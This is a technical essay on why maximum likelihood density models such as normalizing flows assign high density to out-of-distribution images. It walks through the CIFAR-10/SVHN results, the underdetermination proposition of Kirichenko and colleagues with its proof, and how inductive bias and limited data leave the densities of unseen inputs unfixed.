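# Maximum likelihood training, inductive bias and what counts as out-of-distribution

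## Density models, maximum likelihood and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A density model is a generative model that gives every possible input a density, a number that measures how concentrated the model's probability is around that input. Engineers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the product of the training examples' densities as high as possible. The fitted model also gives densities to inputs that were absent from the training data, so it might be used to detect unfamiliar ones. A low density suggests that an input may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution from the one that produced the training data. On images this method often fails, and the model sometimes gives OOD inputs higher densities than inputs from the training distribution. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution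 Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) argues that which inputs get a low density depends mostly on the model's inductive biases and little on the training objective.

### Density, likelihood and training

We write p(x) for the density at an input x. The density is normalised, meaning that its integral over all inputs, ∫ p(x) dx, is 1. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability of that region. A single value p(x) is not a probability and can be greater than 1. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has a density of 10 everywhere in that interval. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with positive density.

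The likelihood of a training set is the product of the densities at its examples, p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_N). A product of thousands of such numbers is unwieldy, so people work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-densities. Natural logarithms give it in nats and base-2 logarithms in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Results for images are usually given in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-density in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

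Two further quantities connect the likelihood to the distribution behind the data. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, measures how spread out it is. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model p fits the true data distribution p_data:

KL(p_data ‖ p) = ∫ p_data(x) log [p_data(x) / p(x)] dx

The KL divergence from the data distribution p_data to the model distribution p is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Splitting the logarithm turns it into −E[log p(x)] − H(p_data), where E is the average over inputs drawn from p_data and H(p_data) is the entropy of the data. Training cannot change this entropy, and the average log-density of the training examples estimates E[log p(x)], so maximising the likelihood minimises an estimate of the KL divergence. Inputs that never occur in the data do not appear in the average E.

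The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic definition of bias in 1980. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 article on selecting biases for learning systems, quote it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. For example, a decision tree and a linear regression fitted to the same points produce a staircase and a straight line, though the data don't require either shape. Inductive bias here means everything apart from the data and the objective that makes training produce one solution rather than another, such as the architecture, the input format and the optimiser. Kirichenko and colleagues use the term to cover the implicit assumptions in a model's architecture and training procedure.

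Much of the evidence comes from one family of models. A normalizing flow maps data to simple noise, usually a standard Gaussian, by an invertible function g, which makes its density exactly computable. If q is the density of the noise, the change-of-variables formula gives

p(x) = q(g(x)) · |det ∂g/∂x|

The first factor is the density of the noise at g(x). The second, the volume term, is the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of g, and it corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space near x. In one dimension, if g halves every number, the density at x is q(x/2) · ½, because the data are twice as spread out as the noise and therefore half as dense. RealNVP and Glow, the flows used in most of the early experiments, build g from coupling layers, each of which changes one part of the input using a scale and a shift computed from the other part. Pixels take whole values from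 0 to 255, so researchers add a little random noise to each one during training. Otherwise a model could assign unlimited density to the exact pixel values. To generate a new image, researchers draw noise and run g in reverse.

### Density as a detector

The case for using density to detect unfamiliar inputs rests on normalisation. Since p(x) must integrate to one, no model can give every input a high density, and any density that training adds around the examples must be removed elsewhere. But normalisation fixes only the total, so it does not guarantee that density is removed from the inputs a user would call strange. Still, the expectation that such inputs will have low density is old and respectable. Christopher Bishop proposed density-based novelty detection for neural networks in 1994, and the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) still gives this expectation as the starting assumption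 of unsupervised detection, while warning that flows can violate it.

A classifier has to pick one of its labels for any input, and it may do so with great confidence even when the input is quite unlike its training data. Rotating a handwritten digit, for example, is enough to make a network confidently name another digit. Part of the appeal of a density model is that, placed in front of the classifier, it could catch such inputs and decline to answer, without needing examples of them in advance. Flows seemed especially well suited to this because a variational autoencoder (VAE) typically gives only a lower bound on the log-density, and a generative adversarial network gives no tractable density at all.

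Setting up the detector requires a trained model, held-out data from the training distribution, and a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 5%. The engineer computes the log-density of every held-out example, finds the value that 5% of them fall below, and flags any new input that scores lower. The examples have to be held out because a model may fit its training examples more closely than fresh ones from the same source.

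To compare detectors without committing to one threshold, researchers plot the share of in-distribution inputs correctly recognised against the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at every threshold, then take the area under the curve, the AUROC. This is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Below 50% the ranking is reversed, so a very low AUROC means that the score separates the two sets well but rates the OOD inputs as more familiar.

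*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OOD inputs from anomalies, although the terms are often used interchangeably. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An anomaly differs markedly from normal data in a way the user cares about, and it can be a rare draw from the same distribution. For example, a hospital patient with an extreme but genuine blood count is an anomaly even though the distribution has not changed. Typed digits, on the other hand, are OOD for a model of handwritten digits, but a user who only wants the digit read correctly may not care. Li and colleagues call this kind of change, which leaves the correct label intact, a covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data, such as aeroplanes for a model of cats and dogs.

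The anomaly literature defines anomalies in terms of density. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". It takes that concept to be the true distribution of normal behaviour for the task, and places anomalies in the distribution's low-probability regions. It also separates low-level sensory anomalies, such as a cut in the texture of a carpet, from semantic ones. A detector, however, has only a fitted density rather than the true distribution, and no information about whether the task concerns textures or objects.

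### House numbers that look more familiar than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the densities it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also trained a Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used a reduced version of Glow that fitted on one graphics processor, though its likelihood was close to that of the full-size model (3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35).

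The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on fresh CIFAR-10 images, so it had not merely memorised the training set. It averaged 2.389 on the house numbers. The clothing model averaged 2.902 on its training images, 2.958 on fresh clothing images and 1.833 on digits. Both models assigned higher density to the unfamiliar images, by about one bit per dimension.

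The gap of 1.075 bits is an average per colour value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), so the gap per image is about 3,300 bits. An advantage of roughly a factor of two in density per colour value therefore becomes a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300 for the whole image.

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the full histograms and found that the whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher values, so a few unusual images did not produce these averages. They found the same pattern when they tested a model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) on SVHN, and when they tested a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, on SVHN and, to a lesser degree, on CIFAR-10. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because CIFAR-10 never overtook SVHN during training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow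 models trained from different starting points did not help either. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow in the same year.

The volume term in the change-of-variables formula contributes to the reversal but is not necessary for it. When Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-density into its two parts, the noise term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as hoped, but the volume term raised SVHN's total well above CIFAR-10's. They then trained another Glow whose layers shift values but never scale them by an amount that depends on the input, which makes the volume term identical for all images. SVHN still had the higher density. The reversal also appeared in RealNVP, in a VAE, and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, so the change-of-variables formula alone cannot explain it.

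These models are now obsolete as image generators. Transformer-based flows such as the one in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reach much better likelihoods, and *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach further while keeping likelihood as the training objective. But the effect persists in later models. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports it for diffusion models and for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for a flow that synthesises speech.

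### The baseline scores, and a lopsided pattern

Kirichenko and colleagues measured the failure by AUROC. They trained RealNVP and Glow on five image sets and tested each model against the other sets of the same format. For the two greyscale sets, they also used NotMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces, as an OOD set. The table gives their results in per cent and shows both directions for each pair of sets where they tested both.

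| Training images | OOD images | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 72.1 | 80.2 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 99.99 | 100.0 |

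In the first row, the RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 gives a random house number a higher density than a random CIFAR-10 image in 94% of pairs. The same architecture, trained on house numbers with the same objective, gives the house number the higher density in 98.4% of pairs, which is close to perfect detection. The choice of training set ought to determine which collection gets the higher densities, but it hardly affects the result. MNIST and FashionMNIST behave the same way, with the digits getting higher densities whichever set the model was trained on.

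Nalisnick and colleagues had already noted that the phenomenon "is not symmetric", and the asymmetry rules out some easy remedies, such as flagging the inputs with the highest densities instead of the lowest. This would score 94% for the CIFAR-10 model against SVHN, but only 1.6% for the SVHN model against CIFAR-10. It would not help with CIFAR-10 and CelebA either, where the two flows are barely better than chance in one direction and mediocre in the other. The usual explanation starts from the fact that images of house numbers and digits are simpler than photographs and images of clothes.

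*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) supports the main pattern for CIFAR-10 and SVHN but complicates it for FashionMNIST and MNIST. Kim and Yoon trained Glow and Residual Flow, which differ in design, on CIFAR-10 and got AUROCs of 8.1% and 2.6% against SVHN. When the models were trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, both exceeded 99%. But their FashionMNIST models scored 73.6% and 88.0% against MNIST, where the 2020 flows had scored 10.8% and 13.3%. Kim and Yoon used the same pictures of clothes and digits, but they enlarged them to 32 × 32 pixels, copied the single grey channel into three, and trained with different settings. Their results do not isolate which of these changes led the models to generally assign lower likelihoods to digits than to clothes.

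## Why the training objective does not rank inputs outside the training set

The 2020 flows and Kim and Yoon's later ones share a training objective, yet they rank digits and clothes in opposite orders. Kirichenko and colleagues had already given an argument consistent with both results. It doesn't rely on anything specific to flows, so it applies to any density model fit by maximum likelihood.

### The argument

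The objective is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_N), which depends only on the model's densities at the N training examples. Two models that agree at those points have the same likelihood, however much they differ on other inputs. Normalisation only requires the total probability to be 1, so if the regions around the examples hold 30% of it, the other 70% can lie anywhere else.

A model that falls short of the best possible likelihood places some probability away from the training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that one can move this probability around freely without changing the likelihood, so infinitely many distributions reach any given likelihood except the global optimum. Trained flows fall short of that optimum, since they give images outside the training set densities close to those of the training images, while an optimal model would give them none.

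Training still returns a single model, so inductive bias must select it from the tied candidates. Kirichenko and colleagues add that an image detector will match people's idea of "unfamiliar" only if the model's biases favour densities that depend on semantic content, because people usually define an image collection by what its pictures show, such as faces or house numbers.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the objective matters less for out-of-distribution detection than the biases built into the architecture. This thesis combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that the training likelihood does not fix the densities of inputs outside the training set, which a mathematical proof can settle. The second is that, in practice, a model's architecture has more influence than the objective on which inputs get low densities. This claim needs experiments because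 it compares two influences on real networks.

### A tie between two densities

Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Model A spreads its probability evenly over the interval [0, 5]. Model B spreads its probability evenly over [0.5, 3.5] and [7, 9]. Each model covers a total length of 5, so its density is 0.2 wherever it is positive. All three examples lie inside both supports, so the likelihood of the training set is 0.2³ = 0.008 under both models.

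The models assign different densities to 4.5 (0.2 under A, zero under B) and to 8 (zero under A, 0.2 under B). A detector built on A would flag 8 and accept 4.5, while a detector built on B would do the reverse. Both models have the same training likelihood, so it can't be used to choose between the detectors. Infinitely many other models tie with them, because sliding the interval [7, 9] to any position beyond 3.5 leaves the likelihood unchanged.

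Neither model has the highest likelihood available. A uniform distribution over [1, 3] has a density of 0.5 and gives a likelihood of 0.125. Model B puts 40% of its probability in [7, 9], where there are no data, so moving that 40% elsewhere would not lower the likelihood.

Most people would probably prefer A, because a separate block of probability with no examples in it looks odd. That preference for simple, connected supports may well be sensible, but it comes from the person, not from the likelihood.

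### Faces and structured images

Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate the same situation for images, with the celebrity faces of CelebA as training data. One distribution, which represents how a person might describe the collection, is uniform over a region of face images that includes faces with a little added noise or a small change in brightness. The other, which represents what a flow learns, is uniform over all smooth, structured images, including house numbers and ImageNet photographs, but not the noisy faces.

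If a uniform distribution over faces and a uniform distribution over structured images cover regions of the same volume, and both regions contain every training face, then the two distributions give the training set the same likelihood. But a house number is OOD only for the distribution over faces, and a slightly noisy face is OOD only for the distribution over structured images.

The volumes could match even though there are far more kinds of structured image than kinds of face, because volume in high dimensions depends heavily on how far each value may vary. For an image with 3,072 colour values, doubling the range of every value multiplies the volume by 2 to the power 3,072. A region that contains only faces, including noisy ones, can therefore be as large as a region that contains vastly more kinds of picture but allows less noise. The drawing is conceptual. Kirichenko and colleagues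 did not measure either region, and the drawing is not evidence that flows learn the distribution over structured images.

### The proposition and its proof

The formal version of the underdetermination claim is their Proposition 1. Let p be a density that never exceeds some bound u, let D be the training set, and let D_OOD be any finite set of inputs. Then for any number c ≥ 0 there is another density p′ such that

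p′(x) = p(x) for every x in D, and p′(x′) ≥ c for every x′ in D_OOD.

So p′ has exactly the same training likelihood as p, but it gives the chosen OOD inputs densities as high as one likes.

The proof constructs p′ by moving probability. It starts with a ball of radius r around each training example. Together the balls cover a region S(r), and its probability under p, P(S(r)), is at most u times its volume. The volume shrinks to zero as r does, so some radius r₀ gives P(S(r₀)) ≤ ½. At least half of the probability then lies outside the balls.

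The next step is to place balls around the OOD inputs, with a total volume of 1/(2c). Let S_OOD be the region they cover. The new density keeps p unchanged near the training examples and spreads all the remaining probability evenly over S_OOD:

- p′(x) = p(x) if x is in S(r₀)
- p′(x) = 2c · (1 − P(S(r₀))) if x is in S_OOD
- p′(x) = 0 everywhere else

Multiplying the density in S_OOD by the region's volume, 1/(2c), gives a probability of 1 − P(S(r₀)). The remaining probability, P(S(r₀)), is still near the training examples, so the total is 1 and p′ is a proper density. Because P(S(r₀)) is at most ½, the density in S_OOD is at least c.

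In a numerical example based on Model A, the OOD input is 8, c = 1 and r₀ = 0.1. The three intervals around 1, 2 and 3 have a total length of 0.6 and hold 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the probability. The interval around 8, from 7.75 to 8.25, has length ½ and holds the other 0.88, so its density is 1.76. The training examples still have a density of 0.2 each and a likelihood of 0.008, but the density at 8 is now almost nine times theirs.

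The proof needs two conditions that Kirichenko and colleagues don't state. The OOD inputs must not be training examples, because p′ has to agree with p at every training example and p might be below c there. The balls around OOD inputs must also not overlap the balls around training examples, or the formula would give one input two densities. To prevent overlap, one can first shrink the training balls until they reach less than halfway to the nearest OOD input, since any radius below r₀ also satisfies P(S(r)) ≤ ½. One can then replace c by a larger number, which shrinks the OOD balls because their total volume is 1/(2c). A density that is at least the larger number is also at least c. Replacing c also handles the case c = 0, where 1/(2c) is undefined. The proof doesn't need the upper bound u, because under any density a region's probability goes to zero as its volume does.

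The density can also have a different height in each OOD ball, or be zero in some, with any spare probability placed elsewhere. So for any finite list of unseen inputs and any order for them, there is a density with the same training likelihood that ranks them in that order.

### Discrete data

Pixel values are whole numbers, so there are finitely many possible digital images, and a model can give each one a probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the part of the proposition about an arbitrarily large c no longer applies, but the underlying argument becomes simpler. If the distinct training images have a total probability of M, any division of the remaining 1 − M among the other images gives the same likelihood.

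For example, suppose there are six possible symbols, a to f, and the training set contains a, b and c once each. A model that gives a, b and c a probability of 0.2 each has 0.4 left over. If it gives all of this to d, d is twice as probable as any training symbol, while e and f are impossible. If it splits the 0.4 between e and f, d is impossible. The likelihood of the training set is 0.2³ = 0.008 in both cases.

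For image models, M is tiny. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged about 10,400 bits per training image, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 to the power −10,400. Even with 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, practically all of the model's probability lies on images outside it, and the training likelihood does not constrain how the model distributes that probability.

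### The best possible fit

The argument makes an exception for the global optimum. For discrete data, this is the empirical distribution p̂, which gives each item a probability equal to its share of the training set. In the lecture notes *Generative Modeling*, Thickstun presents it as the most likely explanation of the data among all possible distributions. It is also the only optimum, because the average log-probability that a model p gives to the training items is −H(p̂) − KL(p̂ ‖ p), and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals p̂.

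The empirical distribution gives every unseen input a probability of zero. Used as a detector, it would flag new photographs of animals as well as SVHN house numbers. Its AUROC for new CIFAR-10 images against SVHN would be 50%, because all unseen images get the same score. The likelihood does determine the probabilities of unseen inputs here, but it doesn't rank them, because they are all zero.

Real flows are far from this optimum. The empirical distribution on 50,000 different images gives each one a probability of 1/50,000, so its negative log-likelihood is 15.6 bits per image, compared with about 10,400 bits for the Glow model.

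No density maximizes the likelihood of continuous data. Suppose that a model of the examples 1, 2 and 3 spreads its probability evenly over three intervals of width w, one around each example. Its density there is 1/(3w) and its likelihood is 1/(3w)³. The likelihood is about 37 when w is 0.1 and about 37,000 when w is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the intervals narrow. *Density estimation with non-parametric methods* describes the limit as a sum of delta functions, which are infinitely narrow spikes at the data points. Hegland and Kaya (2025), in *Probability Density Estimation via Optimal Control*, note that the problem does not even have a piecewise-continuous solution unless someone specifies a form for the density. The "optimal maximizer" of Kirichenko and colleagues, which has positive density only at the training points, is such a limit rather than a density. The workshop version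 of their paper adds that the flow would have to be "arbitrarily flexible" to reach it.

The spikes exclude new data for the same reason that the empirical distribution does. *Estimating Distributions and Densities*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the empirical distribution gives no probability to the interval between two neighbouring observations, although experience suggests that new samples will often fall there. For images, researchers add noise during training that spreads each example over a small cube. A flow would therefore maximise the training likelihood by putting all its probability in those cubes, which amounts to the discrete optimum.

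A model can have an arbitrarily high likelihood on its training set and still give density to other inputs. Suppose the training points are 1, 2 and 3, and a model puts half of its probability in spikes at those points and spreads the other half evenly over [0, 5]. Its likelihood grows without limit as the spikes narrow, while the density at 4.5 stays at 0.1. *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* (Mattei and Frellsen, 2018) proves that the likelihood is also unbounded for a class of neural density models that includes VAEs, when the model produces continuous data with an unrestricted variance. In the paper's construction, part of the probability collapses onto one training example while the rest stays spread around it. A minimum variance restores an upper bound, and models of binary data always have one because no probability exceeds 1. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold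 Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) shows that when data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, maximum likelihood can lead to any smooth distribution on that surface, including a wrong one.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have a different training loss but a similar optimum. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a model that perfectly minimised the loss on its training examples would generate only those examples. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the losses on training and validation images first fall together, then diverge when the model starts to copy training images. A useful model has to be taken from before that point, while it still assigns probability to images it has never seen.

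### Contrived densities and restricted families

One might object that nobody would ever train the p′ of the proof. It is zero nearly everywhere, jumps abruptly at the edges of the balls, and would give almost every fresh example a density of zero, so a held-out test set would expose it immediately. This is a fair criticism of p′, and the proposition certainly does not show that trained models look like it. But ties do not require strange densities. Take any smooth function h that integrates to zero and equals zero at every training example. Then p + εh has the same training likelihood as p, provided that ε is small enough to keep the result from going negative. It can be as smooth as p and can cover the same inputs. (Held-out data are simply more data, and whether more data can remove the ambiguity is a separate matter.)

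People usually reject p′ because it is rough, but roughness has no effect on the likelihood. Statisticians who want smooth estimates have had to add a preference for smoothness themselves. As Hegland and Kaya recount, Good and Gaskins proposed in 1971 to subtract a penalty based on the derivatives of the square root of the density. Hegland and Kaya work with a related objective that also pulls the estimate towards a known distribution chosen by the statistician, such as a normal distribution. Separate settings control the smoothness and the pull. These settings matter most where data are sparse, which is where a detector has to identify unfamiliar inputs.

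A stronger objection is that engineers search only within a chosen family of densities, where the best fit can be unique. *Penalized likelihood estimation of probability density functions using compositional splines* (2026) gives conditions under which it is unique for a finite-dimensional exponential family, a class in which the log-density is a weighted sum of fixed functions plus a normalising constant. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a log-concave density and its distribution function* (2007) proves uniqueness for the much larger family of densities whose logarithm is concave, which excludes densities with two separate humps. In these families, the training data therefore determine the fitted density at every input.

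The maximum likelihood fit is unique only within a chosen family of densities. For the training examples −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1, the best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2. The best log-concave density is uniform between the smallest and largest examples. The best equal mixture of two Gaussians with a common standard deviation has centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two Gaussians could have different standard deviations, one could collapse onto a single example and the likelihood would be unbounded.

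| Family | Density at 0 | Density at 2.1 | Density at 3 | Likelihood of the four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.199 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 0.00021 |
| Log-concave | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| Two-part mixture | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.21 | 3.8 × 10⁻²² | 2.14 |

Under the single Gaussian, 0 has the highest density of any input, including the training examples. Under the mixture, its density is extremely low, far below that of 3. The log-concave fit gives 0 the same density as the training examples and gives 3 a density of zero. Each family gives a definite answer from the same four numbers and the same objective, but the answers conflict. Restricting the family does not escape the argument, because choosing a family is itself an inductive bias, introduced before training begins.

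The two-part mixture's likelihood in the table is about 10,000 times the Gaussian's, but choosing the model family by likelihood as well would favour still more complicated models. A mixture of four Gaussians, each centred on an example with a standard deviation of 0.01, has a likelihood of about 9,900, and narrower ones have even higher likelihoods. Somebody has to decide how complicated or narrow the model may become, because without a limit, maximizing the likelihood produces ever narrower spikes at the training examples.

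Neural networks are far less restricted than a single Gaussian. Kirichenko and colleagues tested what RealNVP flows can represent by training them to raise the likelihood of one image set while lowering that of another. The flows learned to do this in both directions for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and FashionMNIST and MNIST, so the architecture can represent a density that ranks FashionMNIST above MNIST. However, the experiment used a different objective that included examples from the OOD set, and it does not show that the resulting flows would tie with ordinary ones on the training likelihood.

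### From inductive bias to architecture

Before Proposition 1, *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) had already argued that many density models are always plausible for the same data and that maximum likelihood training keeps only one of them. It proposed using a distribution over models instead. But even when many models tie, ordinary training may not find a varied selection of them. The five Glow models that Nalisnick and colleagues averaged still ranked house numbers wrongly, which suggests that something the five runs shared led them to similar densities.

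Architecture is an obvious candidate explanation, though the models also shared an optimiser and an input format. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining which functions are available and the optimiser as selecting one of them. Its experiments keep the architecture fixed because controlled comparisons between architectures are difficult.

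An experimenter who sees only a trained diffusion model could easily attribute to its architecture behaviour that may come from the data or the training target. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports that convolutional networks cannot reach the memorising optimum because they process small patches and treat every position alike. A formula with these two restrictions closely predicts the outputs of trained convolutional models, as mosaics of patches from the training images. The survey adds that the statistics of the images can also produce the reliance on nearby pixels, so the formula's success does not by itself show that the architecture is responsible. It also describes a tendency to fill the gaps between training examples, which comes from variation in the training target.

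The NeurIPS reviewers of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper made a similar point about flows. One wanted the explanations labelled as "untested hypotheses motivated by the observations", and cited two other methods that used the same kinds of model and the same training but detected OOD images well by replacing the raw likelihood with a different score. Their success counts against the idea that flows fail to learn semantic content. It is less of a problem for the claim that architecture shapes the raw densities, because those methods don't change the densities.

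Another reviewer objected that random sum-product networks, which build a density from sums and products of simpler ones, also learn from pixels by maximum likelihood but detect OOD inputs much better. The reviewer concluded that maximum likelihood is not necessarily the cause of the flows' failure and that the reason for it remained unclear. If the comparison is right, it supports the underdetermination claim, because models with the same objective behave differently on unseen inputs. But the two kinds of model differ in many ways, so the comparison does not identify which feature is responsible. The meta-review of Kirichenko and colleagues judged the experiments well thought out but called the findings "mostly empirical", with the usual caveats.

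Li and colleagues, including Kirichenko and Wilson, argued more broadly in 2025 that the density of unseen data is "highly dependent" on a model's inductive biases, and they extended this claim to diffusion models. Isolating the effect of architecture requires changing only the network while keeping the data, objective and optimiser fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues made such comparisons by changing which pixels each coupling layer could use to predict the others.

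## Whether more data or a better fit removes the ambiguity

Proposition 1 keeps the training set fixed, and its altered density p′ would fail on the first new photograph. Unlimited data would break the ties and leave only one density, because each new example is another point where rival densities have to match. It is less clear how far this holds for the amounts of data and the quality of fit that engineers can reach.

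### What unlimited data would settle

As the training set grows, the average log-density of its examples approaches the expected value E[log p(x)], and the KL identity gives

E[log p(x)] = −H(p_data) − KL(p_data ‖ p)

Only the KL term depends on the model, so if the model family contains every density, only the density of the data maximises the objective. (Densities that differ only on a set of zero volume count as the same.) Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) write out this decomposition in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* and call it well known.

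With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the objective would fix the density of every input, including inputs that no training set will ever contain. The data density integrates to one, so a model that matches it has no probability left to place elsewhere. Models A and B from the earlier example would not stay tied. If the data come from A, which is uniform over [0, 5], about 40% of fresh examples fall outside B's intervals, and a single one of them gives B a likelihood of zero. The choice of architecture and optimiser would no longer affect the learned density. The underdetermination claim therefore holds for finite training sets but not in this ideal limit.

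A unique density can still be a poor detector. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply the same identity to data from another distribution Q, whose average log-density under the model is −H(Q) − KL(Q ‖ p). Suppose the training data consist of one common symbol half the time and 1,000 equally rare symbols the other half, while the OOD source produces only the common symbol. Under the exact probabilities, the average log-probability is −4.1 nats for the training data and −0.7 nats for the OOD data. The OOD data score higher even under a perfect model because their entropy is much lower.

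The argument also holds only if the data have a density with finite entropy. Data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, as photographs may, have no such density, and the wrong solutions described in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* remain possible even with unlimited data. In the paper's simplest example, the data are −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. If a model mixes two Gaussians centred on these points, its expected log-density grows without limit as they narrow, whether their weights are the correct 0.3 and 0.7 or, say, 0.8 and 0.2. A VAE fitted to such data gave the value 1 a probability of only 0.53. Held-out data can't reveal this kind of error, because new examples also fall where the model's density grows without limit.

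Digital images avoid the strict form of the problem because researchers add uniform noise to them during training, which gives them a proper density. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that the average log-density of the noisy images is then a lower bound on the average log-probability of the original digital images, so it cannot grow without limit. But densities that are sharply peaked around a surface are still hard to learn, and adding Gaussian noise did not solve the problem in the experiments of *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting*.

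### How little a wrong density costs

Real training uses finite data and stops short of the optimum. What matters in practice is how much likelihood a model loses when its densities for OOD inputs are badly wrong. Take a good model p and any other density q, and mix a small fraction ε of q into p:

p′(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x)

The second term can only add density at a training example, so ln p′(x) is at least ln p(x) + ln(1 − ε). The log-likelihood therefore falls by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.01 nats per example when ε is 1%. That is too small to notice when the CIFAR-10 Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues averaged about 7,200 nats per training image (the 10,400 bits mentioned earlier), and their reduced Glow and the full-size one differed by about 230 nats per image.

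At q's own images, the first term can only add density, so ln p′(x) is at least ln q(x) + ln ε. With ε at 1%, the mixture's log-density there is at most 4.6 nats below q's. If q assigns these images 1,000 nats more than the training images receive, the mixture still assigns them about 995 nats more. Densities with such a lead exist, since the CIFAR-10 Glow assigned images of house numbers about 2,100 nats more, on average, than its own training images.

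Theis and colleagues applied the same inequality to generated samples, crediting the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. They mixed 1% of an excellent model with 99% of a bad one, such as white noise. Then 99 of every 100 samples are noise, but the log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Differences between models on CIFAR-10 can run into the thousands of nats. If the 99% reproduces stored training images instead, nearly all the samples look real, and the log-likelihood still falls by at most 4.61 nats. So neither a good likelihood nor good samples guarantee the other. A bad component with much less than 99% of the weight is enough to harm a detector.

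The training data rule out a model that generates house numbers 1% of the time. The difference of 0.01 nats per example adds up to 503 nats over 50,000 images, which is decisive evidence. Such a model would generate about 500 house numbers in a dataset of that size, and the training set contains none. The data do not rule out much smaller mixture weights, as the table shows for a q that starts with a lead of 1,000 nats and gives the training images practically no density.

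| Fraction ε given to q | Cost per training image (nats) | Cost over 50,000 images (nats) | Lead left to q's images (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 503 | 995 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 5 | 991 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 986 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹⁶ | 770 |

With N training images, the mixture lowers the total log-likelihood by about N × ε nats, so the likelihood is evidence against the mixture only if ε is roughly 1/N or larger. But the lead of q's images shrinks by only log(1/ε) nats. To cancel a lead of 1,000 nats, ε would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴³⁴, and it would take something like 10⁴³⁴ images for the likelihood alone to force it that low. An inductive bias could remove the problem with far fewer images, for example through an architecture that cannot represent such mixtures or an optimiser that never reaches them.

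### Estimation error as the explanation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, base their explanation of the failures on how small these likelihood penalties are. They consider two reasons why a model of CIFAR-10 might give house numbers high densities. Either the true CIFAR-10 distribution does too, or only the fitted model does. They argue for the second, which they call estimation error.

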